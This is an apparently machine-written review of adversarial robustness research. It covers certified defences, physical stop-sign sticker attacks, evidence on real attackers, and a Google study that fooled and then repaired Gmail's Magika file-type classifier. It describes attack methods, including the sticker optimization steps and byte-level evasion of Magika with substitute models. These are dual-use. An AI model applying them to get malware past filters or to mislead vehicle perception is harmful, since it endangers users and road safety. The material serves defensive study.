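Suppose a model classifies three images correctly, with certified radii of 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2, and a fourth wrongly, with a certified radius of 2. Its certified accuracy is 50% at a radius of 0.5 and 25% at a radius of 1. The fourth image counts as an error in both figures, despite having the largest radius, because the model misclassifies it.

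Most of the progress since 2019 has come from helping the base classifier cope with noise. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy pictures. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) instead cleaned each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, and passed the result to an ordinary classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) also trained the classifier on pictures the diffusion model had cleaned badly. The table gives certified accuracy under l2, with clean accuracy in parentheses.

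| Method | Year | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | CIFAR-10, radius 1 | ImageNet, radius 0.5 | ImageNet, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 2019 | 43.0% (75.0%) | 22.0% (66.0%) | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) |
| Carlini and colleagues | 2022 | 65.5% (91.2%) | 35.5% (81.5%) | 71.1% (82.8%) | 54.3% (77.1%) |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 2025 | 62.8% (75.2%) | 46.6% (75.2%) | 74% (79%) | 64% (79%) |

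Researchers usually test three noise levels and report the best one for each radius, so a row can combine results from several models. More noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy, and an operator has to choose one level. The 74% also comes from only 100 images, so its standard error is more than four points and its lead over 71.1% could be due to chance.

Some certified defences use no randomness and instead limit how fast a network's output can change as its input changes, a rate called the Lipschitz constant. For example, a two-class network might answer by the sign of its score. If the score is 0.4 and can change by at most 1 per unit of l2 distance, no change to the input shorter than 0.4 can flip the answer. But the limits multiply from layer to layer, so ten layers that can each double a change give a useless limit of 1,024.

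Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid this by building the network mainly from operations that preserve distances, such as rotations. Their certificates hold with certainty and need no sampling, but certified accuracy is lower. On ImageNet, their best model reaches 22.4% at a radius of 1. On CIFAR-10, they certify 55.8% at a radius of 108/255 (0.42), while Carlini and colleagues certify 65.5% at the larger radius of 0.5, with the help of a classifier pretrained on a much bigger dataset.

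### Certified and attacked scores side by side

The best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of 2023 kept about 85% accuracy under AutoAttack at an l2 budget of 0.5, about 20 points more than the best certified score in the table. The two figures come from different models, so they are not upper and lower bounds on any one model's robustness.

Attacks on a smoothed classifier help show how conservative its certificates are. Cohen and colleagues ran a PGD-style attack on certified ImageNet images, allowing perturbations larger than each image's certified radius. The attack succeeded on 17% of the images at 1.5 times the radius and on 53% at twice the radius. Many predictions therefore seem to hold well beyond the certified radius.

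Comparing certified methods is harder because they have no close equivalent of RobustBench's ranking. RobustBench concentrates on robustness measured by attacks and refers readers to other work for proofs. Researchers mostly copy scores from earlier papers, and the comparison depends on which methods they include. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75 as the best result in its comparison. Hedayatnia and colleagues had already reported 54.6%, and SmoothAdv, a 2019 method, had reached 51.9% when trained with extra data.

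*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) uses a 2023 survey and benchmark of certified methods as a shared point of reference. The paper's method performs worse than diffusion-based methods on ImageNet but runs 9 to 12 times faster.

Speed matters because certification takes a lot of computation. The CIFAR-10 system of Carlini and colleagues processes 825 images a second, so 100,000 noisy copies of one image take two minutes. Certifying the whole test set at one noise level would take a single graphics processor two weeks. Other papers use smaller tests. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024), for example, reports results on 512 images with 10,000 noisy copies each.

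### The argument that certificates do not yet give security

In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure and may even harm security. They call their first objection "detection without distinction". A certificate gives a distance within which the model's answer stays the same. It doesn't show whether the answer is right, so a model that labels every image a cat would earn a certificate for every image. It also doesn't show whether someone has already altered the image.

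Attackers can also produce certified adversarial examples. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) demonstrates this with changes larger than the threat model allows, which made the classifier give a wrong answer with a "spoofed" certificate.

The objection is correct, but Cullen and colleagues overstate it by saying that an operator can reliably act only on the absence of a certificate. Suppose an image arrives with a certified radius of 1.16, and attackers can change images by at most 0.5. The original image lies within 0.5 of the one received, so the model would have classified it the same way. The operator cannot tell whether anyone altered the image, but knows that no alteration within the limit changed the result. The classification may still be wrong, as with any classifier, and the argument fails if the attacker exceeds the limit.

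Cullen and colleagues add that certificates help attackers by showing them where not to search, and recommend restricting access to the certificates. This would help only against attackers who don't have the model, since those who do can compute the certificates themselves. Even with a certificate, no attacker can find a successful change inside a valid radius.

Their second objection is that practitioners have no clear criteria for choosing a scheme. Papers rarely compare methods on computing time, memory and how easily the work can be split across machines, although all three vary greatly. Smoothing needs many passes through the model but little extra memory, and the passes can run in parallel. Interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of values each layer could produce under attack, typically needs one pass but a lot of memory. An annual competition called VNN-COMP compares methods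 like interval bound propagation on shared code and hardware, but it leaves out smoothing and Lipschitz methods.

A certified radius also means little to a reader who doesn't know the data, because a ball of radius 2 might contain many other genuine inputs or none. This objection is the best supported of the three. The mixed noise levels, small test samples and selective baselines in published results make it hard for a buyer to choose.

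The third objection concerns the word "guaranteed". Cullen and colleagues worry that users will take it to cover all attacks and neglect other protections, which would make certification "security theater". A certificate for l2 changes may give no useful guarantee for a rotated picture, and real attackers may not respect any such limit. The proof also doesn't cover the program that runs the mathematics. Rounding errors have already led to attacks on software for differential privacy, another field that offers mathematical guarantees.

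There is little evidence on how often robustness certificates mislead users. Cullen and colleagues cite studies of how people understand privacy guarantees, but none of how people understand robustness certificates. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020), itself a work of certification research, similarly warns that guarantees may create a false sense of security and do not make a model completely safe to deploy. Such warnings show that experts take the risk seriously, but not how often users are misled.

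The best reply to all three objections is that a proof ends the cycle of broken defences within its stated threat model. Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial improvement is still an improvement, but expect the misunderstandings to outweigh it. That may be true of a product sold as "certified", but for measuring robustness, a proof has a large advantage. "Ensemble everything everywhere" was broken by re-tests within months, while Cohen and colleagues' certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 appeared unchanged in Carlini and colleagues' comparison three years later. A better attack could not lower that figure. Even Carlini, Tramèr and Athalye, who between them broke most of the defences in the earlier re-tests, would have to find a fault in the proof, the sampling or the code.

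## The altered stop sign, and whether real attackers work this way

Certificates and robust accuracy apply only to attackers who keep to the threat model. Papers on defences often try to show that such attackers matter by describing an altered stop sign that a self-driving car misreads. The scenario is a good test of whether the score measures security, because researchers have tried it on real cars.

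### Stickers on a stop sign

The best-known altered sign comes from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017). Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues designed black and white stickers to make a classifier read a stop sign as "Speed Limit 45" from many distances and angles.

1. Photograph the sign from different distances and angles and in different light, and add artificially cropped and brightened copies.
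2. Compute a change to the whole sign that fools the classifier, with a penalty that concentrates the change in a few places. These are the places where the classifier is most sensitive.
3. Confine the change to those places, in shapes that look like graffiti, and compute it again.
4. Print the result, cut it out and stick it on.

Write M for the mask that marks where stickers may go, T_i for the adjustment that fits them to photograph i, and y* for the label the attacker wants. The attacker then solves

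$$\min_\delta\; \lambda\,\|M\delta\|_p \;+\; \text{NPS} \;+\; \mathbb{E}_i\Big[L\big(f(x_i + T_i(M\delta)),\, y^*\big)\Big]$$

The first term keeps the change small, and the second penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The third averages the loss for the attacker's label over all the photographs, so that one set of stickers works in many conditions.

The stickers fooled one classifier in 100% of the laboratory photographs and 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving car. For a second classifier, the figures were 80% and 87.5%. But Eykholt and colleagues had built both classifiers and had full access to them. Each classifier also received a picture cropped to the sign, whereas a car first has to find the sign in a street scene. A reply from the same year, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), made that objection. Eykholt's group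 then extended the method to a detector, a model that both finds and labels objects. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition, using altered speed-limit signs.

One success on one car doesn't show how often such attacks work. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues rebuilt three published attacks that hide a sign from a model and tried them on four recent cars from bestselling brands. They designed the stickers to fool two public models, since carmakers keep theirs secret, and drove each car past the sign three times. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

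Of 30 combinations of attack, public model, car and sign, 28 never worked. The other two, which both involved the stop sign and the same car, worked every time. The overall success rate was therefore 6.7%, whereas attacks transferred between academic models averaged 51.6% in the original papers.

Three of the four cars kept signs in memory. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove on, and the three cars still reacted to it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could recognise it. If a car has ten independent chances to recognise a sign, and the stickers work 90% of the time on each, the sign stays hidden throughout only 35% of the time. An attacker who wants the car to detect a fake sign needs just one success in ten tries, which happens 89% of the time even if each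 try has only a 20% chance of working.

When Wang and colleagues recalculated the success rates of some published attacks to allow for this memory, rates of 50–90% fell to 6.6% or less, even for attackers with full access to the model. Memory cannot explain every failed attack on the road, because the one car without it also withstood all six. The cars also drove at only 5 mph for safety, which made the sign harder to hide. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to the sign, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 mph, so it has more time to recognise it.

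### Easier ways to attack

Anyone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can also knock it over. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that this takes no knowledge of machine learning, works from every angle and in any light, and succeeds every time. Covering the sign with a bag would also work. Signs also blow down in storms, and some pedestrians wear T-shirts with road signs on them, so a self-driving car must cope with missing and false signs even if nobody attacks it.

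This argument is strong but incomplete. A fallen sign is obvious to human drivers, and somebody will put it back up, whereas stickers that look like graffiti could stay for months and affect only machines. Gilmer and colleagues accept that an attacker may gain deniability or time from a less visible attack, but they argue that attackers do not need to be subtle and will do something cruder if subtlety fails.

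They sorted attackers by how much freedom they have over the input, and looked for a realistic example of each kind.

| The attacker's freedom | Example |
|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation: may change a given input only in ways that nobody can see | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation: may change a given input in any way that keeps its content | Someone streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally, cropped or re-filmed to get past a copyright filter |
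| Non-suspicious input: may submit anything that looks real to a person | A banned person walks past face-recognition cameras and guards in a subtle disguise |
| Content-constrained input: may submit anything that carries a certain payload | Spam must still advertise, and malware must still run |
| Unconstrained input: may submit anything | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

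Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defences used nearly the same rules, under which the attacker makes a norm-bounded perturbation to a random test image. These rules come closest to the first row of the table, the only row for which Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing real system. The fit is poor even there, because distances between pixel values are a bad guide to what people notice. Moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hardly visible, but for most pictures it is a large change by any of the usual distance measures.

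The paper describes its scenarios as sketches, and the search for a real attacker limited to indistinguishable changes relied on the researchers' own ideas rather than a survey of deployed systems. One good example would refute the claim that no such attacker exists, but it would not affect the broader point that the other four kinds of attacker are common and that the standard rules leave them out.

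The random starting image is just as unrealistic as the small budget. Real attackers choose what to submit, and can try ordinary pictures until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Adversarial training makes a model less secure against this attack. The record CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench misclassifies 6.4% of clean images, so someone who submits ten random ones has a 48% chance of at least one error, compared with 5% for the best undefended model, which is 99.5% accurate.

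Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagreed with the others about this in a separate subsection. He thought the number of errors mattered less than how easily an attacker could find and repeat them. A single FGSM step reliably finds an error on most undefended models, even though such errors make up a tiny share of all possible inputs. In a lecture that year, he added that an attacker who finds one input that causes a mistake can send it repeatedly, which average accuracy does not capture. He still agreed with his co-authors that the standard rules do not model real security, and he named a practical benchmark for more realistic attacks as one of the best things anyone could contribute.

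Gilmer and colleagues also tested whether a network that is robust under the standard rules can withstand a content-preserving attacker. They used the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its l-infinity budget of 0.3. When they altered only the background and left the digit clear, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. In another test, they drew a straight line across the image at a random angle, without using any knowledge of the network, and typically needed six tries to cause an error. Mądry and colleagues had not designed the network for such changes, but an attacker has no reason to avoid them.

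### Malware, faces and licence plates

Other favourite examples fit the standard rules no better. At least two papers defended malware detectors against an attacker who takes a random malicious program and changes a few of the features the detector measures. But malware authors write the whole program and can change anything as long as it still works. Many already encrypt the harmful part and vary the code that decrypts it. Gilmer and colleagues think an imperfect detector can still be useful if it catches known malware from unsophisticated attackers, or if it relies on features that are hard to change.

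Researchers had shown that printed spectacle frames could make a face recognition system mistake one person for another. At a guarded checkpoint, the attacker also has to fool the guard, so a good prosthetic mask works better than strange glasses. If nobody is watching, the attacker can wear anything. Similarly, a driver who wants to avoid traffic fines doesn't need an adversarial licence plate, because a clear spray that overexposes the photograph makes the plate unreadable to both the software and the staff who review the image.

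### What attackers have been seen to do

For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also obtained data from a security company that uses a deep-learning detector to find phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages, most of which were unlike anything in its training data. Among the rest, the researchers found simple tricks that attackers have used for decades, and they published screenshots of 100 evasive pages.

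This sample contains only pages that left the detector unsure, so it would miss any attack good enough to make the detector confidently wrong. Apruzzese and colleagues say that real attackers may be computing gradients, though nobody can prove it yet. Their evidence shows that simple methods work, but it is weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones.

They also studied a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of web pages. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last. Research usually measures the effort of a black-box attack in queries, which leaves out the attackers' working time. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that the four leading security conferences accepted from 2019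 to 2021, only three gave any cost in dollars.

Attackers also face a whole system rather than one model. Facebook's spam detector has four layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers block mass attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning model at the bottom. Spammers get no immediate answer, so they may not know which layer stopped them. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that defences which only work against attackers with limited knowledge are still worth having. Researchers who test defences against attackers with full knowledge of the model would count many of these defences as broken.

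Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, examined eight supposedly real-world cases, most of them from a list kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. They left out cases in which people used no algorithm, such as when users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write racist messages. Several of the remaining cases were academic experiments, and others were weaknesses that researchers had found and reported to the company. Criminals deceived a deployed model in only one case, using stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass face recognition at a Chinese tax office and obtaining $77 million with fraudulent invoices. Raff and colleagues argue that fingerprints, or registration in person, would have prevented most of this.

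Raff and colleagues considered a robust model essential in one case, the antivirus program Cylance. Researchers had worked out which pieces of text the program treated as signs of harmless software, and pasted them into malware. They had rediscovered a trick that spammers used against word filters in the early 2000s. Anyone could take the program apart because the company sold it to home users. In another case, a face-recognition company had exposed its code and training data through a badly configured server, and Raff and colleagues recommended robust methods as part of the remedy.

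Raff and colleagues also calculated a break-even point, as in the earlier calculation for CIFAR-10, but assumed that the robust model does as well on attacked inputs as on clean ones. If attackers have altered 1% of the inputs, such a model breaks even when it gives up just under one point of clean accuracy. The result depends on how often attacks occur, which Raff and colleagues judged for themselves. They do recommend robust models for some organisations, including governments, banks and companies that supply models to others.

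### What an outsider can reach

Most robustness research assumes a white-box attacker, who has access to the model itself. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry to find out how often outsiders have that access (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2023). Only 4.1% described a system where outsiders had both the model and a way to submit inputs, while 34.6% described one where outsiders could submit inputs, with or without access to the model.

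Survey respondents also said how many queries an outsider could make. The table compares their answers with the number of queries that 11 published black-box attacks need.

| Queries | Practitioners who allow this many | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
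| No limit | 15.6% | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that research concentrates on a range of query limits that is rare in practice. The mismatch is smaller than it looks, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows more, and about 24% of the practitioners allowed at least 1,000. The survey probably understates access somewhat, since a quarter of participants skipped at least one question about it but still count in the percentages. It measured the access attackers would have rather than actual attacks, and an attacker without access can still craft images using a similar public model and hope they also fool the target.

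In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) describe how a team at Microsoft attacked deployed systems with millions of users. The team had full access to the code and the models. They concluded that adversarial examples of the usual kind are "not a significant concern for real-world deployments", because most attackers cannot make such small changes to the input and would not limit themselves to small changes. Many of the weaknesses they found were in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. When one model let an invalid input through, the next had to process data it was not designed to handle.

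The team seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even with full knowledge. Evtimov and colleagues therefore suggest that a system should stop answering after several suspicious inputs, a protection that robust accuracy does not measure. They also found that physical adversarial examples on video fool the model in some frames but not in others, so a sudden change in the answer can serve as an alarm. They published no counts and did not name the systems, so outsiders cannot check how general these findings are.

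### Newer evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent work mostly confirms the gap between research and practice but adds no new incidents. *FRAME* (2025), a method for assessing risk, uses a dataset of published attacks in which 52% are white-box, and about 55% in computer vision, far above the 4.1% in the survey by Grosse and colleagues. Digital attacks in the dataset succeeded more often than physical ones in every field, as the tests on commercial cars suggest.

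*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) repeats an earlier finding that most research on attacks concerns evasion, while practitioners worry more about poisoning and stolen models. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites interviews in which practitioners often could not tell threats specific to machine learning from ordinary security threats, so their worries are only a rough guide to the danger.

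elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, reviewed attacks published since 2022 on programs that watch a network for intruders. An outsider normally cannot see such a detector's output, so attacks based on queries fail at the start. Many papers also alter the list of numbers that the detector computes from the traffic. A real attacker can only alter the traffic itself, which must still do its harm afterwards. In the researchers' own experiments, regular retraining on new data weakened gradient attacks even without adversarial training.

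The same two researchers nevertheless used white-box gradient attacks to test about 2,200 detector configurations in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026). They call these attacks the de facto benchmark and admit that their threat model favors the attacker. They give the usual reason for this choice, which is that a detector that withstands a strong attacker should also withstand a weaker one. That reasoning fails if a real attacker can do something the test doesn't allow, such as disguising traffic with changes outside the perturbation budget.

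Both papers cite the 2023 article by Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that real attackers do not compute gradients, so the claim still rests on evidence from 2022 and earlier. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes researchers' gradient attack on the model that identifies file types in Gmail, so at least one deployed system is known to be vulnerable to this kind of attack.

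### In defence of small perturbations

Robustness to small perturbations is necessary, though not sufficient, for the security of a system that accepts uploaded image files, but a system that reads road signs can be secure without it. Someone who puts stickers on a sign doesn't control the background or the camera, so a car's model could have zero robust accuracy at 8/255 and still correctly read every sign an attacker could physically produce.

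Even where robustness to small perturbations is necessary for complete security, improving it may not make a system any safer. Attackers use the easiest method that works, so blocking a harder one changes little while an easier one remains. The score is more useful if robustness to small perturbations carries over to other attacks. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues thought it did not. Later tests by Li and colleagues suggest that it does in part, but least reliably for changes such as warping and recolouring, which are closer to how a pirate alters video of a boxing match.

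Another defence is that researchers should solve a simple problem before a hard one. When Goodfellow and his colleagues introduced the norm-bounded game in 2014, they hoped its solution would carry over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues object that the best methods since then mostly train directly on the metric. This is a fair description of adversarial training. Still, if researchers cannot make a model withstand changes of eight levels per pixel value, they are unlikely to do better against an attacker with more freedom.

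The score also has uses that don't depend on any attacker. Raff and colleagues advise most companies against robust models, but they defend the research because it raises the question of what models learn and why.

Finally, the evidence about attackers comes from past behavior. Raff and colleagues expect adversarial attacks to eventually become the easiest ones left as companies fix their ordinary security problems. Gilmer and colleagues' argument depends partly on the effort and expertise that a subtle attack requires. AI agents that can write such attacks reduce both, although knocking over a sign will still take less effort.

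### What official texts require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists adversarial examples, along with poisoning and attacks on confidentiality, among the threats that developers must address where appropriate. It sets no perturbation budget, standard attack or minimum score, but the European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks. The Act has been in force since August 2024, and most duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

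NIST's taxonomy of attacks, whose current version was published in March 2025, is voluntary guidance. It gives developers and regulators common names for attacks and describes known countermeasures and their limits, but does not set a passing score. Neither the taxonomy nor Article 15 requires anyone to report robust accuracy. Article 15 refers to measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, which allows for protections outside the model, such as query limits and human review.

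## Gmail's file-type classifier, attacked and repaired

Until recently, Gmail's malware filter relied on Magika, a neural network that anyone could download and study. Magika identifies an attachment's file type so that Gmail can choose among its malware scanners, sending a PDF to one built for PDFs and a Word document to one built for Office files. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (October 2025), ten researchers from Google and Google DeepMind measured how easily an attacker could mislead Magika, and they then helped repair it.

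Gmail checks attachments in three stages. A fast check compares the file with signatures of known malware. If nothing matches, Magika and some older tools identify the file type. The file then goes to one or more specialised scanners, which are too slow and expensive to run on every file. Google's *Magika* (2024), the post announcing the model's public release, reports that the model led to 11% more files being sent to the specialised document scanners.

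Fooling a specialised scanner is hard because it examines what a file does. *Improving Malicious Document Detection in Gmail with Deep Learning* (2020) describes Google's document scanner, which takes each document apart, extracts any small programs inside it and undoes attempts to disguise them. Magika only has to tell file types apart, and it reads just 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. An attacker who gets a PDF sent to the scanner for Windows programs may avoid the PDF scanner.

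In *Magika*, Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (2024) reported about 99% accuracy across 113 file types, but warned that attackers could use the public model to find small changes to a file that would mislead it. The older tools were no safer, since an extra space could sometimes make them misidentify a file. With Magika, Gmail identified ordinary files more accurately, but for some file types it came to depend on a model not designed to withstand attack.

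### Two attackers and a count of bytes

In the researchers' threat model, the attacker wants to get a malicious attachment delivered. The attacker starts with working malware, written without considering Gmail's defences, and then alters it. Planning for the defences from the start might make evasion easier, but the researchers assumed that few people are skilled at both writing malware and attacking neural networks.

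The researchers considered two levels of attacker knowledge. Assuming full knowledge is usually generous to the attacker, but it was realistic here because Gmail seemed to use the parameters Google had published. They checked this by sending files through Gmail and comparing its behaviour with the public model's.

An attacker with limited knowledge has the public design and training code but not the deployed parameters. This attacker can train substitute models on similar files and hope that changes that fool them also fool Gmail. The attacker can also send test files to Gmail and watch what happens.

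The researchers measured the size of an attack by the number of bytes changed, known as the l0 distance. Malware does not need the limit on changes that keeps an image's label correct, because a file that still does its harm is still malware after a thousand changes, and nobody inspects the bytes by eye. The researchers accept this, but use the count as a rough measure of difficulty and to compare defences.

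Their attack uses the gradient to find influential bytes, tries new values for them and keeps the best change. At first they did not require the altered file to still open. They then allowed changes only in parts of the file that are ignored by the software that normally opens it, and tested seven common file types, including PDFs, Office documents and ZIP archives.

| Model under attack | Attacker | Bytes changed | Files misidentified |
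|---|---|---|---|
| Public Magika | Full knowledge, file may break | 5 | 90% |
| Public Magika | Full knowledge, file must keep its format | 13 | 90% |
| Retrained copy | One substitute model | 10 | 35% |
| Repaired model | 512 substitute models | 50 | 20% |

Thirteen bytes are about 0.0004% of a three-megabyte file but 0.8% of the bytes Magika reads. With no limit on the number of bytes changed, the attack on the public model always succeeded, even when the file had to keep its format.

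The second and last rows are the study's main results, but comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the repair, because the attacker in the last row also knows less. A better baseline is a retrained copy attacked by someone with many substitutes. That attack did almost as well as one with full knowledge, so most of the improvement seems to come from the repair.

### From a misrouted file to a delivered one

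Misleading Magika is only one step towards getting malware delivered. Suppose a file has passed the signature check. Let m be the chance that Gmail misroutes it, w the chance that the wrong scanner misses it, and c the chance that the right scanner misses it. If only one scanner examines each file,

$$P(\text{delivered}) = m\,w + (1-m)\,c$$

For illustration, suppose the wrong scanner misses 80% of malicious files (w) and the right one misses 5% (c). Cutting the misrouting rate (m) from 90% to 20% then reduces the chance of delivery from 72.5% to 20%. If the wrong scanner were as good as the right one, misrouting would make no difference. The study measured m on many files but gives no figures for w or c.

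The paper's only evidence about the whole system is one malicious PDF. The researchers chose a file that popular antivirus programs did not detect, so that the signature check would not stop it. They also had to get past the older file-type tools and Gmail's rules about file names. Gmail then delivered the file to a second account they controlled. It opened normally on one version of Linux, but on other systems the recipient might have had to be persuaded to open it.

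This shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would work. The 90% figure applies to Magika alone, although the study's abstract mentions it in the same sentence as sending malware over Gmail. The researchers do not report sending the same PDF, presented in the same way, without the changes aimed at Magika. Since popular antivirus programs had already missed this file, Gmail's PDF scanner might have missed it too.

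Research on self-driving cars shows how far results for one component can differ from results for the whole system. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested published attacks that hide stop signs from object detectors. They filmed altered signs on a real road, measured how often each detector missed them, and fed those rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and braking. The most effective attack hid the sign from its detector 71% of the time, but the simulated car never ran a stop sign in tests at 25 to 35 mph.

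The attacks worked at the wrong distances. At 30 mph, the simulated car needed about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, one of the attacked detectors still detected it in 90% of frames, early enough for the car to brake. The team then redesigned the attacks to account for the car's braking distance and the apparent size of the sign, which raised the share of runs with a violation by around 70 percentage points. The first result therefore reflected a flaw in the attacks, and the car was still vulnerable to better ones.

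In Gmail, an error in one model could make a good scanner useless, whereas in the car the rest of the system made up for one model's errors. Testing the scanner alone would not have revealed the problem. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024) recommends testing malware filters from end to end, or testing each component only on the files that earlier stages would pass to it. Attackers complicate this further because they can influence which files reach which component.

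### Six attempts at a repair

The researchers wanted to keep the public model available but stop attackers from using it against Gmail. They tried six ways of making the private model different from the public one or harder to fool.

The simplest defense was to retrain the classifier from a different random starting point. Attacks prepared on one substitute model then succeeded only 35% of the time with ten changed bytes, but attackers could regain most of their earlier success rate by training more substitutes and finding changes that fooled all of them. Varying the network's architecture had a similar effect.

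Another idea was for the private model to read slightly different parts of the file, at positions Google kept secret. Attackers who trained up to 4,096 substitutes with different guesses at those positions still succeeded more than 90% of the time. They could also save computation by sending test files and watching the results to narrow down the positions.

These three changes had little effect on accuracy on ordinary files, but adversarial training reduced it. Training on files with ten altered bytes lowered it from 99% to 97%, and training with 15 lowered it to below 90%. If a two-point loss carried over to real traffic, Magika, which processes hundreds of billions of files a week, would misidentify two billion more in every 100 billion. The protection also disappeared once an attacker changed more bytes than the training had allowed for.

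This team prepared its training attacks against the fixed public model. The adversarial training that works best for images, developed by Mądry and colleagues, instead attacks the model as it learns. A method closer to theirs might have made the classifier more robust, but it could also have reduced its accuracy further.

The fifth method, similarity unpairing, adjusts the public model so that its gradients point in different directions from the private model's. Accuracy hardly changed, but attackers again recovered much of their success by training more substitutes in the same way.

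The method Google adopted borrows from encryption. Before the private model reads a file, a program divides the 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks of 16 and scrambles each block with a secret key, using one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally has at least ten. The researchers trained the model to recognise file types from the scrambled bytes. An attacker without the key can train substitute models with other keys, but file changes that fool those models seldom fool the real one.

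More AES rounds would hide the patterns that the model needs. In a standard AES round, changing one byte affects four bytes of its block, and after two rounds it affects all 16. Accuracy on unattacked files fell sharply as the researchers added rounds, but they describe the loss from a single round as small. The scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file.

The attacker needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time, even with 512 substitute models trained on different keys. Some of those successes may have been ordinary mistakes, since changing many bytes at random also caused misclassifications. Google put the repaired version into Gmail, and the researchers say none of their attacks still work against the deployed system.

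### Raising the attacker's costs

The researchers wanted Magika to stop being the weakest part of the filter, but didn't expect to make it immune. They said an attacker with full access to the repaired system could still succeed, as could one who searched long enough by sending files to Gmail. The repair would therefore probably do little to raise Magika's score on a leaderboard like RobustBench, which assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the model.

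Kerckhoffs' principle allows a secret key that the owner can replace. Replacing the key here would require retraining the model, because it was trained on bytes scrambled with the old one. Training the original Magika took nearly seven days on one graphics card, so a leaked key would be inconvenient but not disastrous.

The study also reports attack success as a curve across budgets, as Biggio and Roli recommended, whereas RobustBench gives a score at one budget. A test that allowed only five changed bytes would have made adversarial training look effective, but the curve shows that the protection fails when slightly more bytes can be changed.

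The number of bytes changed is a poor measure of an attacker's effort, which limits what a curve plotted against it can show. The researchers found that most common binary formats could hold more than 1,000 freely chosen bytes near the start of the file. Once a program is choosing the changes, changing 50 bytes may take hardly more effort than changing 13. Training hundreds of substitute models probably takes more effort, but the study doesn't estimate how much.

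*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) tries to count an attacker's costs more realistically. A query that a security system flags as malicious costs the attacker more than one it lets through, because it can lead to a suspended account. If an ordinary query costs one cent and a flagged one costs a dollar, an attack with 2,000 queries, half of them flagged, costs $1,010. An attack with 10,000 queries, 200 of them flagged, costs only $298. The paper's redesigned attacks reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, though some needed many more queries in total.

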